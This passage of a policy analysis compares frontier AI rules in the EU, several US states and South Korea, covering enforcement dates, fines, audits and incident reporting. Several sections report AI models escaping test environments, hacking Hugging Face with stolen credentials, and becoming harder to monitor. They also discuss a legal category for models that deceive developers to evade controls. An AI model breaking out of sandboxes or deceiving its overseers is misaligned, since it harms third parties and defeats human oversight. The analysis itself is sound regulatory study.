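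This second year was meant to give companies and officials time to learn the job. Stieffatre reported in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* that signatories needed time to put the code into practice. In an announcement carried by EUbusiness, the Commission promised that the AI Office would spend the year helping developers comply. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents the companies, describes the Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. The AI Office was also short of staff. Only 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety when Virkkunen gave the figures.

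OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Because of the delay, the Commission did not gain the power to compel either company to explain until shortly afterward. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about OpenAI's incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

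The third gap covers models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Under Article 111 of the Act, their developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers may have trained these models without keeping the records the Act now requires, and they cannot easily remove data from a model after training. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do not ask developers to retrain old models where that is impossible, or to recover information about training data where doing so would be a disproportionate burden, but developers must disclose and justify these omissions.

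### Three models under one timetable

Suppose a company releases three systemic-risk models in Europe, in June 2025, September 2025 and September 2026.

The company has no duties under this part of the Act when it releases the June 2025 model. Nothing changes for that model in August 2025, when the duties start for new models, or in August 2026, when the Commission gains its enforcement powers. By 2 August 2027, the company must meet all the duties in Articles 53 and 55 for the model, from documentation to incident reporting. The Commission can first fine the company over the model on that date, about 26 months after release.

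All of these duties apply to the September 2025 model from its first day on the market, but the company cannot be fined until 2 August 2026. If the company skips the evaluation at release and completes it in March 2026, the Commission would struggle to fine it, because the breach ended before the power to fine began. The company could be fined if the evaluation is still missing in August 2026.

The model released in September 2026 has no grace period. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the systemic-risk test, even if the model has not been released. The Commission could therefore fine the company for a missed notification while the model is still in training.

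| Model's release | Duties start | Commission can first fine |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| September 2025 | On release | 2 August 2026 |
| September 2026 | On release, with notification earlier | As soon as the company breaches a duty |

Although the first two models came out three months apart, the duties for one start almost two years before the duties for the other. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, just early enough to qualify for the later date. Under the guidelines, further work by the same company on the same large training run counts as part of the same model. A developer could therefore keep refining a model from June 2025 and argue that it still has until 2027 to comply.

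This delay matters more for models with downloadable weights than for models that only the developer can run. Companies usually retire the latter within a couple of years, but other people can keep using and modifying downloaded models for as long as they like. By August 2027, a risk assessment could come too late to affect the copies already in circulation.

### From information request to fine

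The Commission usually begins by asking for documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the company. The company must supply the information, even if it answers through a lawyer.

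The Commission can evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. A Commission regulation of 20 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, including every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the inspectors are testing, so that the developer cannot prepare answers to the tests or tune the model to pass them during the evaluation.

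The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. When it judges their independence, it considers any ownership, management or staff they share with AI developers, and any contracts with those developers over at least the previous 12 months. This test may shrink the pool of candidates, because many good evaluators have worked for the developers.

As a next step, the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties, add safeguards against a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company may instead offer its own commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. The Commission can then fine the company for breaking commitments it could previously have abandoned.

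The last step is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for a start-up with a turnover of €200 million, because 3% of that would be only €6 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company can see the evidence against it, subject to protection for other people's trade secrets.

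The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. Refusing an information request is itself punishable (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In an emergency, if there is prima facie evidence of a breach, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. That power could be valuable with frontier models, because a full investigation might outlast the period in which a model is most dangerous. But officials would need to recognise the danger quickly. The regulation setting out the procedure also did not enter into force until 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers.

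### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. The confusion may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests, which appeared on the weekend of 29 August. The 24 August date has no official confirmation. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, but it did not name them or say when it had sent the requests (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026).

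One set of questions covered safety and security, including outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that the copyright questions went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler adds that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions on their duties under Article 55.

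The letters were titled "Simple request for information". TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was not naming the recipients because the requests were simple. In EU competition law, a company can ignore a "simple" request without penalty. Article 91 of the AI Act makes no such exception for general-purpose models, so a developer that ignored a letter because of its title could be fined.

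By October, the dispute was about whether the Act covered the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described them as the first test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, also reported that lawyers contested the Act's reach.

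The companies' best argument is probably Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If an unreleased model escapes from a laboratory, the developer can say that the Act did not yet apply to it. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it helps little if the company already sells the same model in Europe. A broad reading of the exemption would leave a gap in the Act when developers know least about what a model can do, while a narrow one could bring much more internal research under the Commission's supervision than companies expected in 2024.

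Virkkunen said in Lisbon on 9 November that all the companies had answered the August requests and that officials were analysing the replies. The Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, which affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed, as Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reported from the same briefing. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

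Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report an incident within days of discovering it is of limited use if the company does not discover it. Better monitoring would remedy this, so the questions about monitoring may matter more than those about past incidents.

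According to Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, the Commission was still gathering information. The same issue covers an open letter from the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, backed by two members of the European Parliament. The groups want the AI Office to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, withdrawals and fines. They also want it to be able to verify what companies report, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Verification requires staff, and Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

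### How the high-risk dates moved

High-risk systems are used for tasks in which mistakes can seriously harm people's safety or rights, such as scoring loan applicants or controlling part of a medical device. Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and show that a system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. Most makers expected to do this by following harmonised standards, which give them a legal presumption of compliance.

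The standards were late for several reasons. The Commission requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, so the committees began work on a text that was still changing. International standards for managing AI already existed, but they mostly help an organisation control risks to its own goals, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by hiring software is harder to measure than overheating in a machine, and national delegations had to agree on how to test for harms of this kind. Many of the experts did this work alongside their regular jobs.

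National governments were late too. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, but according to 高, only eight member states had done so by March 2026.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the duties on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused. That November, the French and German governments called for a one-year delay for high-risk systems, and the Commission proposed a delay the next day as part of a package to simplify digital law. More than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the package, arguing that it would weaken people's rights. A delay does leave job applicants and borrowers without the Act's protection for longer.

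The first version of the resulting amendment, the AI Omnibus, tied the start of the duties to a Commission decision that enough standards or other guidance were available. Duties on systems such as job-screening software would start six months after that decision, and duties on AI built into regulated products 12 months after it. If the Commission never made that decision, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

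Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, preferred dates that companies could plan around, so they removed the trigger and kept only the latest possible dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the proposal, the duties could have started before these dates but not after them. The change therefore gave companies certainty at no disadvantage to them, but removed the chance of earlier protection for the people the rules are meant to protect.

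The amendment had to become law before 2 August 2026, when the original duties were due to start. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated the amendment from the rest of the package and hurried it through. They signed it on 8 July and published it on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later. EU laws normally enter into force 20 days after publication, which would have been 13 August.

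Postponement also exempts more products. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A company that sells hiring software in November 2027 can now benefit from this exemption, but could not have under the old date. However, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

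Lawmakers moved quickly on some rules. The same amendment banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applied on schedule from 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That was 128 days after the amendment entered into force. A ban on one kind of output needs far less technical preparation than a duty to manage every risk of a product.

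### Why the frontier dates held

The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in force and did not delay the Commission's powers over them. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 had already left the dates for both unchanged, so any increase in lawmakers' worry about frontier AI during 2026 may have contributed but cannot be the main reason.

A better explanation is that frontier developers had a code to follow. It appeared just before their duties began, and they then had another year before anyone could fine them. Makers of high-risk systems had no finished standards, and their duties and penalties were due to start together. When the standards fell behind schedule, there was no grace period to cover the delay, so lawmakers postponed the duties themselves.

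The frontier rules also needed fewer institutions. A single office in Brussels supervises a few dozen companies, so the timetable did not depend on 27 governments setting up authorities. By the time the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the duties had applied for more than three months and most leading developers had signed the code. Suspending rules that companies were already following would have looked like a bigger retreat than postponing rules that had not yet started.

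Politics probably had the same effect. Makers of cars, machines and medical devices employ many Europeans and face the high-risk rules directly, while most frontier developers are foreign. But this explanation has limits, since Mistral AI asked for a delay and the American government was openly hostile to European digital rules. The Omnibus even enlarged the AI Office's role, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. For instance, the office now oversees AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and can inspect the developer's premises in those cases.

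### Who can change what

Only Parliament and the Council can change the dates in the Act, and only after the Commission proposes a change. The Omnibus was the first formal set of amendments to the Act, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes. It took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force.

The Commission can change some details by itself through a delegated act, which amends technical parts of a law within limits that the legislators set. For example, it can update the compute threshold for systemic-risk models or the list of what a developer must document. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The July 2026 regulation on model access and fines is an implementing act, and a committee of national officials votes on such acts before the Commission adopts them.

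| Who decides | Means | Examples of what it can change | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament and Council | Amendment | Start dates, duties, maximum fines | Both must agree to a Commission proposal |
| Commission | Delegated act | Compute threshold, contents of documentation | Parliament or Council can object |
| Commission | Implementing act | Inspection procedures, common rules if the code is inadequate | Committee of member states |
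| AI Office | Guidance and choice of cases | How patiently it treats a company | None before it acts; courts can review formal decisions |

An implementing act can sometimes have much the same effect as a postponement. Under the Omnibus, the Commission can limit how the AI Act applies to a product if another EU law already sets equivalent requirements for its AI, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The start date stays the same, but part of the Act no longer applies to that product. Slow enforcement can also have the effect of a delay. If the AI Office spends another year sending friendly letters instead of enforcing the rules, developers will in practice have had a two-year grace period that legislators never voted for.

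The Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires the Commission to check every year whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need changing. The Commission must assess how well the AI Office works by 2 August 2028, and must report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. These reviews can lead to a proposal but do not change any duty by themselves. A problem that appeared just after the 2029 report might not be covered by a full report until 2033, unless an incident or a worried government forced the Commission to act sooner.

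### Fixed dates or readiness

The case for waiting until standards are ready is that companies should know how to comply before they face fines. Without standards, a careful company may spend heavily on the wrong tests while a careless one does very little, and a regulator would struggle to prove that either was wrong. Tying the duties to the standards' completion can also protect people sooner than a fixed date would, if the standards are finished early.

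But the companies that would have to comply also have engineers on the standards committees, so they help decide when standards are ready. If their duties start only after the standard does, each month the committees spend arguing saves them a month of compliance costs. The Commission's proposal had a final deadline, which limits the delay but still leaves companies with a reason to use all the time available. A trigger would also have required the Commission to decide, under heavy lobbying and with no agreed measure, when enough standards exist.

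A fixed date gives companies a reason to want the standards early, provided they believe the date will hold, and the Omnibus made that harder to believe. Suppose compliance costs a company 10 a year, or 14 in the first year if it starts late and has to rush. If it prepares on time and lawmakers postpone the duties by a year, it has spent 10 that no rule required. If it waits, it spends 14 if the date holds and nothing that year if the date moves. With a 40% chance of another postponement, waiting has an expected cost of 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, compared with 10 for preparing on time. A company can expect to save money by waiting whenever it thinks the chance of postponement is above about 29%. If enough companies reason this way, few will be ready when the duties are due to apply, which becomes an argument for another delay.

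The timetable for frontier models suggests a way to keep late guidance from postponing a duty. Lawmakers set one date for the duty and a later one for enforcement, so late guidance used up part of the grace period instead. They could go further by making only the start of fines depend on readiness and requiring companies to report what they are doing before then. The regulator would learn from those reports, as the EPA did from factories' reports of toxic releases, and could see which companies were stalling.

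Comparing the frontier rules with the high-risk rules is a weak test of this design, because the frontier rules cover far fewer companies and their code of practice was ready only just in time. The design would also be a poor one for a danger that could cause its worst harm within the grace period, as the break-ins of July 2026 nearly showed.

If the standards for high-risk systems are still unfinished in early 2027, companies will ask for more time again. The last amendment took about eight months, so the Commission would have to propose another by roughly the end of March 2027 for it to take effect before the 2 December deadline.

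## How American states add duties in steps

American states have passed a series of laws, each turning a little more of what developers already did voluntarily into a legal duty, whereas the European Union put most of its duties into one law and then phased them in. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have been a much bigger first step, but the governor vetoed it.

### The vetoed bill and the expert report

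The 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the bill would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, and made developers more clearly liable for harm. If a violation caused death or serious damage, the first fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. Several of the largest developers fought the bill.

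Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in its analysis of a later bill, he agreed that California needed safety protocols and clear consequences for bad actors, but wanted a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He then asked the scholars Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead an expert report.

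Bommasani and colleagues published the final version in June 2025 without endorsing any particular bill. Under their "trust but verify" approach, developers design their own safety measures but must disclose what they do, and others have ways to check it. They concluded from case studies of consumer products and energy that a regulator can draw on an industry's expertise as long as someone independent verifies its claims.

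Besides whistleblower protection, they recommended a safe harbour for outside researchers, meaning legal protection when they test a model in good faith. Without it, a company could threaten to sue researchers or close their accounts. They also recommended that the state collect reports of harm after a model's release, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects. Existing agencies could act on many of those reports without new powers over AI.

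SB 53, written by Scott Wiener, the senator who also wrote SB 1047, put part of this into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor. The law contains mainly the "trust" half of the report, plus protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents. An earlier draft required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. The law also has no safe harbour for researchers. Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI still lobbied against the bill, while Anthropic supported it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025).

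### What SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53*, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes operations used to refine the model after the original training run. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

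California's law applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, even if the developer is based elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. California also has unusual leverage because so much of the industry is there. The governor's office counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state in 2025.

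A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

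A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries cover a period that release rules miss, since a company can use a model internally for months before customers have access to it.

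The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

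Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law counts four events as critical:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
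- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The fourth event needs no victim, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

Employees whose work involves these risks can report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers, and the company must not punish them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. These protections do not cover contractors or employees in other departments who discover a problem.

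Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which applies only to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It can only recommend changes, so the legislature must vote again to set a new threshold.

### A duty to follow your own plan

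Suppose a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test whether each new model can help someone make pathogens. Before 2026, if the company skipped the test, a regulator would probably have had to argue that the company had deceived consumers. Under SB 53, California can seek a fine simply because the company broke its promise. But if the framework had promised only to consult outside experts "where appropriate", skipping the test might not be a violation.

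SB 53 therefore falls between a promise and a rule, because the company decides what to promise and the state can enforce it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* goes further and interprets the catastrophic-risk standard as a duty of care that courts can evaluate. This seems too generous, since a duty of care requires a company to behave reasonably, while the main duty in SB 53 requires it to follow its own document.

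The sharpest criticism comes from *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group that favours stricter rules. ARI points out that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and that it can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. ARI is right that the law sets no minimum, but the company must at least give its reasons in public, which some developers had not done when they weakened their Seoul frameworks. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the law does not prevent that kind of change.

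The fine gives companies only a small reason to promise less. The maximum for one violation, $1 million, is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. A company with yearly revenue of $10 billion takes in about $385 million in two weeks. If skipping a test avoids a two-week delay and saves 1% of those sales, the company saves almost four times the maximum fine. A lawsuit and the publicity around it would probably worry the company more than the fine.

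Even so, vague wording has no drawback for a company, and a careful lawyer will prefer it. The pressure to be specific comes mostly from outside California. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU code have already agreed to divide dangerous capabilities into measurable tiers, so publishing something much weaker in California would be awkward. Companies that have not signed have more room to be vague.

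### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. ARI cited New York's requirement for reasonable safety protocols as the remedy for SB 53's lack of a minimum standard.

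Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature. These replaced much of the text with provisions modelled on SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, so New York gave up most of the minimum that ARI had praised. The act still goes beyond California's law by requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours and write more detailed frameworks, and by creating an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

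Illinois added an audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The House had passed the bill unanimously and the Senate nearly unanimously. Each large developer will have to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Parts of the law take effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties take effect a year later.

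In the biologists example, an Illinois auditor could ask for the test records and discover that nobody had run the test. Without an audit, California may learn of this only from a whistleblower or a leak. But the auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company whose framework promises very little can still pass.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
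|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, with amendments in 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 FLOP; large developers above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 FLOP; audits for large developers only |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a more detailed framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents; hire an auditor |
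| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Unconfirmed |

OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025. In 2026 it endorsed the stricter Illinois bill and, on the day the House passed it, released a governance framework designed to fit all three states' laws. By then it had already done the work of complying in California, and an audit duty would also bind its competitors. Its change of position suggests that a modest first law can make the next one easier to pass, though the evidence comes from only one company.

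### What the first year showed

SB 53 was partly meant to produce evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who reviewed the law in November 2026, see this as a way to avoid regulating either too early or too late.

It is too early to judge the law by that standard. The state's yearly summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints do not start until 2027, and neither does the review of definitions. Most of what the public knew about AI incidents in 2026 came from the companies' announcements and journalists.

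An incident that year exposed a gap in SB 53's duty to report. In July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Nobody died or was injured, so three of the four reportable events probably did not apply. The fourth would apply only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether they had. CalMatters reports that advocates of stricter regulation want a lower threshold so that developers must report hacks like this one.

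When California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, the reported claims rested on older laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition and does not mention SB 53. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 per violation. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53, but courts can count many violations in a single course of conduct.

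The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. He alleges that the company's safety promises were deceptive and that it missed signs of earlier escapes. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

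Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still regard SB 53 as a "critical first step". Besides more capable evaluators, they want California to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems fully automate AI research. They also list basic questions officials have yet to settle, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

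Their verdict is not fully independent. Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 expert report, also helped write this one and has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works for the state office that receives the incident reports. But John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, reaches a similar view of the starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Neither judgment is evidence that SB 53 has made any model safer.

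### California returns to audits and shutdowns

California had already begun its next step in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The Illinois duty to hire an auditor raises the practical problem of who decides which auditors are competent and independent enough to do the work. The California laws address that problem but are not a substitute for the duty itself.

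On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to speed up both laws. They must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. If they meet the second deadline, California will have a list of auditors one month before Illinois starts to require audits.

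The same order asked for advice on further duties. The report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that, under the central proposal, the state would set baseline safety standards instead of the companies, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. SB 53 contains neither requirement. Under the proposal, a developer would have to pass the state's test even if it had written "where appropriate" into its own framework.

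The state would license the verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. Officials might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of the nonprofit evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. Smaller changes listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* would cut developers' deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

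Two of the proposals would give the state power over AI development. Officials could limit the use of AI to design more capable AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their research. The state could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous model.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal under which officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control to order a shutdown. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and then investigate what happened. A shutdown order would work best for a model that runs only on the developer's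 own computers, because downloaded copies could keep running.

All of this needs new legislation. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, but Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will make most of the decisions.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, included the audits and the kill switch. Its audits would have started in January 2026, about six months before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody can show that an auditor would have spotted the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, and in 2026 California was still deciding who qualified as an auditor. The smaller law also gained the support of at least one major developer, and two other states copied it. But the expert report recommended independent verification in June 2025, and California could have begun licensing auditors then without requiring anyone to hire one.

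### Do the state laws conflict?

The main objection to this approach is that developers will face different rules in every state. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that experience with other digital technologies has shown a regulatory patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", and wants one federal law that overrides state laws. Many companies agree. Anthropic's Jack Clark supported SB 53 but also called federal standards essential to avoid a patchwork.

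The objection is weak so far for frontier models. These three laws differ mainly in how much they require, so a company can generally obey one without breaking another. A developer that writes a framework detailed enough for New York, reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor for Illinois should also meet most of California's requirements. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. SB 53 also lets California accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule instead of a state report, if the federal government ever adopts such a rule.

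The objection is stronger for AI law in general. According to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), state legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots alone in 2026, and 14 states under one party's control enacted laws on these chatbots or similar products. A small company that sells a chatbot nationwide may have to read all of those laws. The main frontier duties, however, apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford lawyers to review each state's rules.

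Small differences could still become burdensome as more states join. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the states agree on the broad outline but disagree on definitions and scope. If ten states each defined a reportable incident differently, a developer responding to a break-in would have to compare ten definitions within two or three days, when its engineers should be containing the damage. States could avoid this by copying one another's definitions and differing only on deadlines and audits. California's proposed 48-hour limit would be easy to reconcile with New York's 72-hour limit, because a company that met the first would also meet the second.

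## How South Korea, Japan and China combine binding and voluntary rules

American states have mostly turned existing voluntary commitments into law, whereas South Korea, Japan and China each passed binding AI rules early but left a large gap in them. South Korea set safety duties for the most capable models but suspended the fines. Japan passed a statute with no penalties. China has regulated chatbots offered to the public since 2023 but left the worst risks of frontier models mostly to guidance and company commitments. In late 2026, Japan and China were drafting stricter rules, while South Korea was still working out how to apply its existing ones.

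### South Korea's duties without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers three types of AI, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. "High-impact" AI makes automated decisions in sectors such as energy, transport and finance. Generative AI needs a label when people could mistake its output for the real thing. The "high-performance" category covers frontier models.

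Article 32 requires a company responsible for a high-performance model to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The company must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. An AI system can be both high-performance and high-impact, as Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out, and the company then also has duties under Articles 33 to 35.

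South Korea's compute threshold for Article 32 is 10^26 FLOP, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*. California uses the same figure, and the EU's is one-tenth as high. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that Article 32 covers a model above the threshold only if it also uses cutting-edge technology and poses a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights.

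In January 2026 the ministry believed that no model in the world met these criteria. The compute threshold alone probably doesn't explain this, because OpenAI was already complying with California's law, which uses the same number. Officials have more discretion under the other two conditions to decide that a very large model is not covered. The ministry also took this view before Anthropic released its Mythos models and before AI agents broke out of their test environments in July. After those events it would be hard to argue that no model poses a significant risk to safety. But until the ministry decides that some model qualifies, no company has to comply with Article 32.

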